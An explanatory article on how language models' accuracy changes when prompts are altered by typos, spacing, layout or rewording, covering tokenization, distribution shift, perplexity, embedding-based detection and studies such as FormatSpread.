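# How language models perform when prompts are altered to fall outside their training distribution

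## Language models, prompts and the text they are trained on

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use one by typing a *prompt*, such as a question or an instruction. The same question can be written with a typo, in capitals, as a table, or in rare words. Language models often answer these versions differently, though a person who understands the question usually would not. Researchers alter prompts to measure how much the form affects the answers. Much of the researchers' vocabulary comes from statistics, where *distribution shift* means a difference between the examples a model learned from and the examples it later handles.

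### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model gives each candidate word a probability. In the book's example, the 
words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" is 0.77.

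Language models answer questions in the same way. Given the prompt "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because its training text contained many questions followed by their answers. Since the answer is a likely continuation of the prompt, any change to the prompt, even one that seems trivial to a human reader, could in principle change which continuation is most likely.

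"Word" is a simplification, because language models work with *tokens*, each of which is a word or a piece of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that every token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a list of values that represents the token. The model does not receive the spelling itself. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by frequency, so a common word gets its own token while a rare one is split into pieces.

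A model learns its probabilities in *pretraining*. The training procedure goes through a large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Most developers reveal little about what comes after that. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage of one model family. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then added 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. Then came *fine-tuning*, which is further training on smaller, purpose-made material:

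- In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce good responses to example prompts. When the prompts are instructions, the usual name is *instruction tuning*.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, one better than the other, and makes the better kind more probable.
- In reinforcement learning the model generates its own responses and a scoring rule grades them, for example by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. Training then raises the probability of whatever scored well.

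Ettinger and colleagues built two main products from the same base model: Olmo 3 Think, which writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Other developers put both behaviours into one model, with a switch. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how the switch works in Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. With *reasoning mode* on, the model writes its steps in a marked block before the response. With the mode off, the software inserts an empty block, after which the model has learned to respond at once. Researchers can therefore compare the two modes without changing the model's parameters. *SyntaxBench* (2026), for instance, tests Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B both ways. The labels can be misleading, though, because *SyntaxBench* also lists a "non-thinking" configuration of DeepSeek-R1-32B in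 which the model reasons as before and its reasoning text is simply not counted.

### What a typo does to the input

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models dictionary definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word defined, in this case "cygnet". The tokenizer splits the clean phrase into a / young / swan, but it splits "a youneg swan", which has one stray letter, into a / you / neg / swan. A human reader sees a misspelling of a familiar word, while the model's input now has two tokens unrelated to youth in place of the token for "young".

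Typos reduce models' accuracy less than one might expect. Tsuji and colleagues kept only definitions that each model had answered correctly, so accuracy on the clean text was 100% by construction. With one typo, accuracy was 86% for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, 93% for the one with 9 billion and 95% for the one with 27 billion. The researchers put the typo in the word that mattered most for the answer, so a typo in a random place would presumably lower accuracy less.

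How the pieces fall depends on the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues list what several of them do when "doctor" turns into "doctro":

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | doctor | doct / ro |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | doctor | do / ct / ro |
| mBERT (Google, an older multilingual model) | doctor | doc / tro |
| ByT5 (Google, works on single bytes) | d / o / c / t / o / r | d / o / c / t / r / o |

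How a tokenizer handles a misspelling also depends on how common the misspelling is. A tokenizer built from web pages full of the typo "teh" may well have a single token for it, and so would not split it into several.

To measure the effect of tokenization, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that were identical except for their tokenizers, each with about a billion parameters. They tested the models on easy questions with typos, keyboard slips, scanning errors and missing spaces. On average, the models lost 15% of their original accuracy in English and 21% in the other four languages. The model with the ByT5 tokenizer lost 14% in English, almost as much as the average, even though a typo only swaps, adds or removes a few of its symbols. It should have lost much less if unfamiliar tokens were the only cause, so something besides tokenization must also reduce accuracy, at least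 in models this small.

Tokenizers also split correctly spelled words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which one tokenizer splits into O / str / ich / es, and reports that models generally do better when every word in the input stays whole. But tokenizers mostly split rare words, so rarity may account for part of that gap.

### Distributions, and what it means to be outside one

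The *distribution* of a body of text is how often each kind of text occurs in it. Newspapers contain many complete sentences, a lot of politics and few misspellings. Comments on social media have a different mix. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) gives the example of a translation system that a company trains mostly on news articles and people then use to translate such comments. To a human, this is the same task with different text. Michel tried a comment containing "actualy", "hARD" and "tbh" (short for "to be honest") on Google Translate in May 2018, and the French version ended in a meaningless "hb".

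Distribution shift is generally defined as any difference between the training and test distributions. Michel points out that this definition is too broad to be very useful. It would include a test that reversed the correct answer to every yes-or-no question, and failing that test would not count against a model. Altered prompts better fit the narrower notion of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not. Michel also distinguishes "local" shifts, which one can produce by transforming individual examples, such as by adding typos to each question in a test. The rule that turns one prompt into another is a *prompt alteration*, and each altered version is a *variant*.

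Text that resembles the training text is *in-distribution*, and text so unlike it that the training distribution gives it little or no probability is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. The line is fairly easy to draw for the news translator, but much harder for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens from the web, where misspellings, slang and broken formatting are common. A question with two typos may be ordinary text for such a model, while the same question in an obscure cipher probably is not. Fine-tuning makes the line even harder to draw, because a prompt can be common as web text and still look nothing like the instructions used in fine-tuning. Researchers therefore try to measure how unusual a prompt is, for example by its perplexity, a score that is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the text's tokens.

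### Benchmarks and the custom of one wording

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the model produces one response per prompt, the evaluator compares it with the known answer, and the score is the average over all questions. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and computer science.

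Each benchmark question normally has a single wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* that the main reason is comparability, because two scores mean little side by side if the models answered different texts. Instructions are usually fixed too. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* that MMLU and two other large collections, BIG-bench and HELM, had one instruction template per task, which lets anyone test a new model against the same text. Another reason for using a single template is that testing many takes a lot of computation. Even with only 100 questions per template, the experiments of Mizrahi and colleagues came to about 6.5 million test instances.

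Those experiments showed how much the choice of template can affect performance. The team reworded the instructions for 25 tasks, about 200 ways each, and ran up to 16 models on them. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On another task, a model that ranked first under one instruction ranked ninth under an equivalent one.

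Lunardi and colleagues got a milder result. They had GPT-4o mini reword each question in six benchmarks five ways, and tested 34 models. Scores fell, but the ranking of the models stayed relatively stable. Two differences in design probably explain most of the disagreement. A new instruction affects every question in a task, while the effects of rewording questions separately partly cancel out. The models' average accuracies also ranged from 24%, which is no better than guessing among four options, to 87%, so only large changes in score would have altered the ranking much.

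Testing models with a single prompt has continued since these findings. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reports that the default prompts in MTEB can make a model look better or worse than it typically is. MTEB is a benchmark for embedding models, which convert text into numbers for search and similar uses. The paper tested only six small models, but Mizrahi and colleagues made the same complaint two years earlier.

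*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) states in symbols the expectation behind all such tests. Let *x* be an input with correct answer *y*, and *x′* an altered version whose correct answer is still *y*. A robust model *f* should still answer correctly, so that *f*(*x′*) = *y*. An alteration that keeps both the correct answer and all the information needed to reach it is *meaning-preserving*.

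Each alteration has to be checked to see whether it qualifies. Wang and colleagues cite a study of existing methods in which a significant portion of the altered examples no longer had their original answer or caused human raters to disagree. Mizrahi and colleagues checked their machine-written instructions by hand and rejected 10% for one benchmark and about 16% for another. Some cases are borderline. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "The number of days in a week is" to "The number of days in a weak is", 6 of their 14 models answered incorrectly. The altered question has no answer if read literally, but almost any reader would understand what was meant.

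Two kinds of robustness come up throughout this research. *Distributional robustness* is how well performance holds up when the mix of prompts changes without anyone deliberately looking for failures. *Adversarial robustness* is how well it holds up when someone chooses each input, within set limits, to make the model fail.

### From new domains to new wordings

Until about 2020, a typical language-processing system did one job, such as deciding whether a review was favourable, and learned it from one labelled dataset. Researchers were already testing such systems by changing the source of the text or by damaging it. Wang and colleagues recount that Jia and Liang caused question-answering systems to make mistakes in 2017 by adding a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph, and that Belinkov and Bisk showed in 2018 that typos and misspellings badly affected translation systems that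 worked character by character. Michel helped build a test from text that was naturally noisy, using Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese and professional translations of them.

Pretraining considerably reduced how much performance models lost on unfamiliar text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) split datasets by genre, topic or source, then trained models on one part and tested them on another. When judging how similar two sentences are, an LSTM (an older type of neural network, without pretraining on this scale) lost over 35% of its performance on the unfamiliar part, while RoBERTa, a pretrained model, gained slightly. BERT, another pretrained model, was trained on transcribed telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on further calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8%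 on face-to-face conversations. Larger versions of the same models did not have smaller gaps between familiar and unfamiliar text. More varied pretraining text seemed to help, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not credit quantity alone, because GloVe, an older method that did worse, had used about 840 billion tokens, compared with BERT's 3 billion.

None of these systems took instructions. A review classifier received only a review, so only the review could vary. Once a single model could perform any task described to it, the description became part of the input, and its wording could also differ from the training data. Mizrahi and colleagues cite an early sign that this matters. In a 2023 study by Sun and others, models did better with instructions used in their training than with rewordings people had written by hand.

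## How to tell whether a prompt is unlike the training text

Researchers often describe altered prompts as out-of-distribution without checking that they are, mainly because checking is difficult when few developers publish their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of what AI companies disclose, lists training data among the topics they disclose least about. It also finds problems in how companies report the overlap between training text and test questions.

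Even with access to the training data, the lack of an exact match is weak evidence that a prompt is unfamiliar to the model. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) searched the training data of Meta's OPT model for 108 prompts that ask for the topic of a news article. Only 9 appeared there word for word, although the prompts were ordinary English, such as "What is this piece of news regarding?" It is more useful to estimate how much *similar* text the model learned from, and there are several ways to do that.

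### Which training text?

A prompt can resemble the text from one stage of training but not another. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of generalisation experiments, therefore classifies the experiments partly by where the shift in data occurs, for example between pretraining and test data or between pretraining and fine-tuning data. An altered prompt can be compared with three bodies of text.

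The broadest is the pretraining text, which is what most researchers have in mind when they call a prompt out-of-distribution.

The prompts used in fine-tuning are a much narrower set. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested OPT-IML, a version of OPT fine-tuned on instructions. Most of its fine-tuning instructions about film reviews contained the word "review", but using that word in the test prompt did not help. The 30-billion-parameter version classified film reviews correctly 88.8% of the time when the prompt used "review", 92.9% with "appraisal" and 93.1% with "commentary".

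Finally, when a prompt contains worked examples, its question can differ from them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a city and its country, then a second city whose country it had to name. Accuracy was 90%. They then used two example cities from one country and asked about a city in another. Accuracy was 89% when the examples came from Vietnam, 82% for Zimbabwe and 72% for Suriname. The model may have copied the country from the examples, but that alone would not explain why Suriname lowered accuracy so much more than Vietnam.

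### Perplexity

Perplexity combines the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text into one number. For a text of *N* tokens *u*₁ to *u*ₙ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, reversing the sign and taking the exponential. A perplexity of 100 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 100 equally likely options.

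As an example, take "a young swan" and "a youneg swan" again, with invented probabilities:

| Tokens | Probabilities | Average negative logarithm | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a / young / swan | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 4.61 | 100 |
| a / you / neg / swan | 0.1, 0.001, 0.00001, 0.001 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

One stray letter makes the perplexity ten times higher. The effect is much smaller in a longer prompt, because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens. If the same typo occurred in a 50-token prompt with a perplexity of 10, and the other probabilities stayed the same, the perplexity would rise only to about 12.5. So a prompt can contain a very unusual word and still have an ordinary perplexity.

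Using perplexity as a proxy assumes that the model fits its training data well enough to give low probability to text unlike that data, as *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) states openly. Even if this holds, perplexity also depends on other things. Among a handful of generated texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), perplexity was lowest for a repetitive text and one with very simple vocabulary and structure, and highest for a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound.

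Repetitive text has low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict from the one before it, even if such text was rare in training. Short texts tend to have high perplexity because their tokens have little context, so it is safer to compare a prompt with its own altered version than with a different prompt of another length. Perplexity also cannot distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned model's probabilities reflect both.

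### Phrase counts and embeddings

A few developers do publish their training text, which makes it possible to count phrases directly. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. Haller and colleagues looked up every 6-gram of a statement in Dolma, the open corpus behind the Allen Institute's first OLMo models. If the statement has *m* such runs, and run *gᵢ* occurs *c*(*gᵢ*) times in the corpus, its score is

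$$\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}c(g_i)\right)$$

A sentence of eight tokens has three 6-grams. If they occur 900, 100 and 0 times, the average is 333 and the score is about 5.8. Counts of 1,000, 0 and 0 give the same score, so one stock phrase can hide that the rest of the sentence is new. Phrase counts also don't account for paraphrase. Replacing a single token can change six 6-grams, even if the new word is a common synonym.

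Phrase counts and perplexity sometimes give conflicting results about how familiar a prompt is. Haller and colleagues list both for every subject in MMLU. "Moral scenarios" has the second-highest phrase score, which should mean it is very familiar, but its perplexity is above the median.

*Embeddings* are better suited to recognising paraphrases. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts that the model processes in similar ways tend to get similar lists. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used embeddings to detect text unlike a model's fine-tuning data. Their model wrote summaries of BBC news articles. They averaged its final internal values over all the tokens of an article to get the embedding, and then proceeded as follows:

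1. They computed embeddings for 10,000 training articles and recorded the mean *μ* and the covariance *Σ*, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
2. For a new text with embedding *z*, they computed the Mahalanobis distance, (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*z* − *μ*). A deviation adds more to this distance if the training articles vary little in that direction. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Being off by 2 adds 1 to the distance for the first number and 16 for the second.
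3. They computed the distance to 10,000 general web texts in the same way and subtracted it. A positive result means that the new text is closer to the general web than to BBC news.

Ren and colleagues judged such scores by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the embedding score had an AUROC of 0.83 when computed on the article and 0.96 when computed on the model's summary. The perplexity of the summary had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. Perplexity did better on informal stories from Reddit, at 0.91, but the embedding scores were almost perfect there. Perplexity was computed on the model's output, so these results don't directly show how well the perplexity of a prompt would do.

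The team also tested a translation model. The embedding score recognised noisy Reddit comments of the kind Michel had helped to collect (0.94, against 0.63 for perplexity), but it failed on legal text, with 0.39. Legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated it well. I̶t̶ ̶m̶a̶y̶

 be the label that was wrong, since the researchers had classed legal text as out-of-distribution because of its source.

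Comparing embeddings requires a sample of the reference text, and it works best when that text is narrow, like BBC news. Pretraining text drawn from much of the web is too varied to form one compact cluster from which to measure a prompt's distance. Embeddings are therefore more useful for comparing a prompt with fine-tuning data than with pretraining data.

### Whether familiar prompts get better answers

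If these proxies are useful, models should do better on prompts that score as familiar. Gonen and colleagues found in 2022 that models often did. The team started with a few handwritten prompts per task and used other models to reword them into about 100 or more. They tested these prompts on three sizes of OPT and on Bloom, a multilingual model, and averaged each prompt's perplexity over 1,000 inputs.

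On the news-topic task, the correlation between perplexity and the accuracy of the largest OPT model was −0.77, so the model was usually much more accurate on prompts with lower perplexity. Most of the other correlations were also negative, but on film reviews the same model did slightly better with *higher* perplexity (0.14). In word translation, part of the effect came from putting quotation marks around the word. Prompts with the quotation marks had lower perplexity and better results, and the correlation was weaker among prompts that all had them.

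Gonen and colleagues also tried choosing prompts by perplexity alone. The three lowest-perplexity prompts beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 percentage points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom. The results for individual tasks ranged from a gain of 10.2 points to a loss of 12.5. All the prompts were fluent English, so the study provides little evidence about prompts with typos or ciphers.

Leidinger and colleagues contradicted the general claim a year later. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one property at a time, such as the tense, the modal verb or the choice of synonym, and tested five models on six datasets. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was positive in some cases and negative in others. On one inference dataset, it was −0.59 for OPT 30B and 0.46 for LLaMA 30B. Prompts with rare synonyms often did as well as those with common ones, or better.

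Both teams tested the 30-billion-parameter OPT on the same collection of film reviews. Gonen and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.22, and Leidinger and colleagues got −0.37. With the model and the dataset held fixed, the choice of prompts was enough to reverse the relationship. I would expect

 correlations of this kind to be fragile when all the prompts are fluent and differ by only a few words.

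Newer evidence favours common wording, at least when the problem itself is reworded. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to reword grade-school mathematics problems with more common and with rarer words. It kept 738 pairs in which three annotators all agreed that the meaning was unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy with rarer words | Accuracy with commoner words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
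| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

Lu and colleagues estimated how common a sentence is from the geometric mean of its word frequencies. The inverse of this mean is the perplexity of a very simple model that ignores context. They took the frequencies from general word lists, not from the models' training data. The instruction for the rarer versions also asked for "more complex words", so some of the eight-point difference may be due to complexity. Still, the result is compatible with that of Leidinger and colleagues, who changed a word or two in an instruction without changing the text to be classified.

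Perplexity can also become less informative as text gets less familiar. Ren and colleagues compared people's ratings of their model's summaries with the perplexity of each summary. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.256 for BBC articles and only 0.068 for chat conversations. Translation showed a similar but milder decline. Across all the datasets together, combining perplexity with the embedding scores predicted quality better than perplexity alone (0.42 against 0.30).

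*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) found a related problem when comparing versions of a model saved at different points in training. On familiar data, versions with lower perplexity scored better (correlation −0.94). On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities. The paper attributes this to rising confidence. A very confident model can be right more often and still have a high perplexity, because in the few cases where it is wrong, it gives the correct token almost no probability.

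### Testing knowledge with true and false statements

Haller and colleagues went a step further and looked inside the models. A wrong answer to an unfamiliar prompt could mean that the model has the knowledge but fails to apply it, or that the knowledge itself is tied to familiar phrasing. To find out, they gave true and false statements to ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset, True-False, consists of simple factual sentences. For MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, the team joined each question to one of its possible answers. They then altered the statements in five ways:

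- Typos changed, removed or added one to five characters.
- Punctuation noise put a stray mark after every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- "Yoda" word order rearranged the clauses, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- Negation reversed whether the statement was true.
- Machine translation turned it into French or Spanish.

The main tool was the *probe*, a small classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal values at the last token of each statement. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. A third method was to ask the model whether the statement was correct and compare the probabilities it gave the two answer letters.

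The team trained new probes for each kind of altered text, since a probe trained only on clean text might fail on typos just because the model's internal values had shifted. If a newly trained probe also fails, true and false statements have become harder to tell apart inside the model, at least for probes of this kind.

With Llama 3.1 8B and the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC is the same measure as AUROC, here the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false one. It fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarised the decline as the slope of a line fitted to AUC against average perplexity, so a more negative number means a faster decline:

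| Model | Neural-network probe, True-False | Neural-network probe, MMLU | Direct question, True-False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −1.30 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 | −0.70 |

The two positive slopes for Gemma are no larger than their standard errors, so they are consistent with no decline. The paper's summary that representations degrade regardless of the model is therefore too strong.

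The slope for the 70-billion-parameter Llama also needs careful interpretation because it measures the loss of AUC relative to the rise in perplexity. If a larger model finds altered text less surprising, the same loss of AUC gives it a steeper slope. When the models were asked directly, the 70B model's performance declined less than that of the 3B and 8B models. The paper calls its slopes standardised, but several are below −1, which is impossible if both quantities were rescaled to the same spread within each regression, so the slopes are more useful for rough comparisons than as exact measurements.

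Haller and colleagues compared perplexity with 6-gram counts in Dolma, using an OLMo model and about a dozen versions of the True-False set. Versions with rarer phrases tended to have higher perplexity (correlation −0.69). This is decent support for using perplexity as a proxy for unfamiliarity, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained and concerns averages over whole datasets, not single prompts. AUC also fell as the text became less familiar when they measured familiarity by phrase counts instead of perplexity.

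The team repeated the analysis on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly on the original benchmark. AUC started higher but declined at nearly the same rate.

For typos, punctuation noise and Yoda word order, the probes' AUC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Two other results are harder to explain by unfamiliar text. Translation into French and Spanish lowered AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Both languages are presumably common enough in the training data to be familiar, so something else must explain the loss. Translation errors may have contributed. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' AUC, but it made the model's direct answers worse.

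The other awkward result concerns the subjects in MMLU. One would expect subjects with lower perplexity, which the training text presumably covered better, to withstand alterations better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the opposite was often true:

| Subject | Perplexity | Average length | Original AUC | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional medicine | 5.0 | 111 | 0.77 | −2.25 |
| High-school US history | 6.3 | 215 | 0.81 | −1.80 |
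| High-school world history | 8.5 | 238 | 0.83 | −2.04 |
| Marketing | 15.4 | 27 | 0.91 | −0.79 |
| Sociology | 16.0 | 22 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| Electrical engineering | 19.3 | 19 | 0.64 | −0.20 |

Haller and colleagues infer that more training text on a subject may do little to improve robustness. The table supports this only weakly, because the subjects with low perplexity also have much longer questions, and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity whatever their subject. The AUC for electrical engineering also had little room to fall, since it started at 0.64 and guessing gives 0.5. A fairer comparison would use subjects with equally long questions and similar starting AUCs.

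### Defining the shift by the task

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem of undisclosed training data by defining distribution shift in terms of the procedure that solves a task. In one task, the model has to decide whether a price lies between two bounds. The procedure is to check that the price is above the lower bound and below the upper bound, and everything else in the prompt is background. A shift is a change to the background, or to the kind of values filled in, that leaves this procedure intact.

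They don't use the training distribution because it is often inaccessible. Even with access, it would be hard to quantify, because nobody knows which features of the text the model relies on, and a prompt can be rare in ways that don't affect the answer.

The tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct included these changes:

| Task | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the price within the bounds? | Different currency sign | 96% | 91% |
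| Is the price within the bounds? | Typos | 96% | 80% |
| Which name is not repeated? | Names in Chinese | 98% | 83% |
| Which name is not repeated? | Reworded as a story with a question | 98% | 71% |
| MMLU | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo, Charlie, Delta | 65% | 60% |
| MMLU | Extra option stating that A is correct | 65% | 55% |

Huang and colleagues deliberately selected changes that lowered accuracy, so these drops don't indicate how much such shifts usually matter. They wanted to predict which individual answers would be wrong, so they located the internal values that represent a step of the procedure, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. They copied those values from the model's run on a new prompt into its run on a prompt it had answered correctly, and checked whether the output changed as the procedure requires. This predicted errors better than the other methods in 8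 of 10 shifted settings. With the changed currency sign, for example, it had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's confidence in its first output tokens. The method requires knowing the procedure, which is realistic for comparing prices but much less so for a question about international law.

The task-based definition is easier to apply than the training-based one and closer to what users care about, since anyone who changes a currency sign expects the model to compare the numbers in the same way. But researchers cannot use it to show that unfamiliar text caused an error. Prices in other currencies are common on the web, so the 5-point drop may have nothing to do with rarity. Researchers can test that explanation with the training-based definition, provided that they measure familiarity separately from accuracy instead of inferring it from the drop.

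In practice, the task-based definition still depends partly on the training data. Huang and colleagues filled their unaltered prompts with values that are frequent in pretraining text, so their baseline relies on a judgement about what the model has seen. For most altered prompts, researchers can both check that the same procedure still gives the right answer and report the perplexity before and after the change. An alteration that keeps the procedure valid and barely changes the perplexity, as translation did for Haller and colleagues, can reveal a real weakness without being out-of-distribution in the usual sense.

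## Alterations that keep the meaning: typos, layout and wording

Most prompt alterations change how a question looks or reads without changing its answer. Researchers make them with short programs or grammar rules, or by asking people or another language model to reword the text.

### Typos and spacing

A program that adds typos needs a kind of error and a rate. The usual errors imitate slips at a keyboard. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", they look like this:

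| Error | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Neighbouring key | What is the capitsl of Australia? |
| Swapped letters | What is the captial of Australia? |
| Deleted letter | What is the capitl of Australia? |
| Added letter | What is the capiital of Australia? |

Studies of typos can differ a lot in how much text they damage, depending on how they set the number of errors. If the program damages each word with a probability of 5%, this six-word question stays clean 74% of the time (0.95⁶), while a 200-word passage gets ten typos on average. Haller and colleagues instead used a fixed number of typos per prompt, which damages a larger share of a short question than of a long one.

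Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, altered prompts with neighbouring-key errors, swaps, changed capitals, missing punctuation and extra spaces. Each variant contained one or more of these changes, but they do not give a rate per word. One of their questions was "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?", to which the right answer is no. Llama 2 Chat, with 13 billion parameters, answered yes to the original question and to a version with extra spaces, but correctly answered no when the question was in capitals.

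Across seven models and three datasets, average accuracy on the altered questions was 0 to 4 percentage points lower than on the originals. The alterations included rewordings and some added text as well as typos, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of typos. The averages also understate how much individual answers changed, because many wrong answers became right while other answers went from right to wrong.

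### Layout and the FormatSpread search

Benchmark prompts usually have labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", and someone has to choose the punctuation, capitals and line breaks around them. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much these choices matter. They first wrote a grammar, which is a set of rules that generates every permitted layout. Its basic unit is a field, consisting of a label, a separator and a slot for the text. In "Passage: [text]", the label is "Passage" and the separator is a colon followed by a space. A format joins several fields, and the grammar can vary:

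- the separator after each label, such as a colon, a double colon, a dash or a line break
- the spacing or punctuation between fields
- the capitals in the labels ("Passage", "PASSAGE" or "passage")
- the numbering of options (1, A, a, I or i) and the marks around it, as in (A), A. or [A]

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same labels, ignoring capitals. "Passage" may become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Some combinations are excluded because they look unnatural, such as a line break after each label when the fields share one line. If the options change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too.

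Testing every format is expensive. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, a single task would take 320,000 runs of the model. Sclar and colleagues therefore built FormatSpread, which estimates the gap between the best and the worst format from far fewer runs. It uses a method called Thompson sampling:

1. Each format gets a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible accuracy is. At the start it is centred on the accuracy of the task's original format.
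2. The program draws one random accuracy from every distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It runs the model with that format on a small batch of questions, such as 20, and updates the format's distribution with the results.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has used half of the budget. It then spends the other half looking for the *worst* format in the same way, starting from what it has already learned.

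If the original format has an accuracy of 60%, every format starts with Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 7.5 / 12.5 = 0.6. If the model then answers 8 of the first 20 questions correctly with some format, that format's distribution becomes Beta(15.5, 17), with a mean of 0.48. The program will rarely test it again while looking for the best format. With 320 formats and 51,200 runs in total, the estimated spread was within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of runs evenly among the formats gave an error of about 4 points. FormatSpread resembles an adversarial test because it searches for the worst case, although all the candidates are layouts that an ordinary user might choose.

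The team tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The best-known figure from the study, a gap of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, is an extreme case. Yet some results were even more extreme. Here are several cases in which one small change made a large difference:

| Format with lower accuracy | Format with higher accuracy | Accuracy |
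| --- | --- | --- |
| passage:[text], answer:[text] on a new line | passage [text], answer [text] on a new line | 4% → 83% |
| Passage::[text] Answer::[text] | Passage:: [text] Answer:: [text] | 8% → 64% |
| Sentence[I]- and Sentence[II]- | Sentence[A]- and Sentence[B]- | 36% → 61% |
| COMMENT: and ANSWER: | comment: and answer: | 61% → 71% |

The first of these tasks is to decide which of four kinds of stereotype a passage expresses. An accuracy of 4% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model was probably giving the same rare label repeatedly. These scores come from comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked the text that the model wrote, the order reversed for what appears to be the same pair of formats. The version with colons scored 61% and the version without scored 33%. So even this very large gap is weak evidence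 about which layout is better in general.

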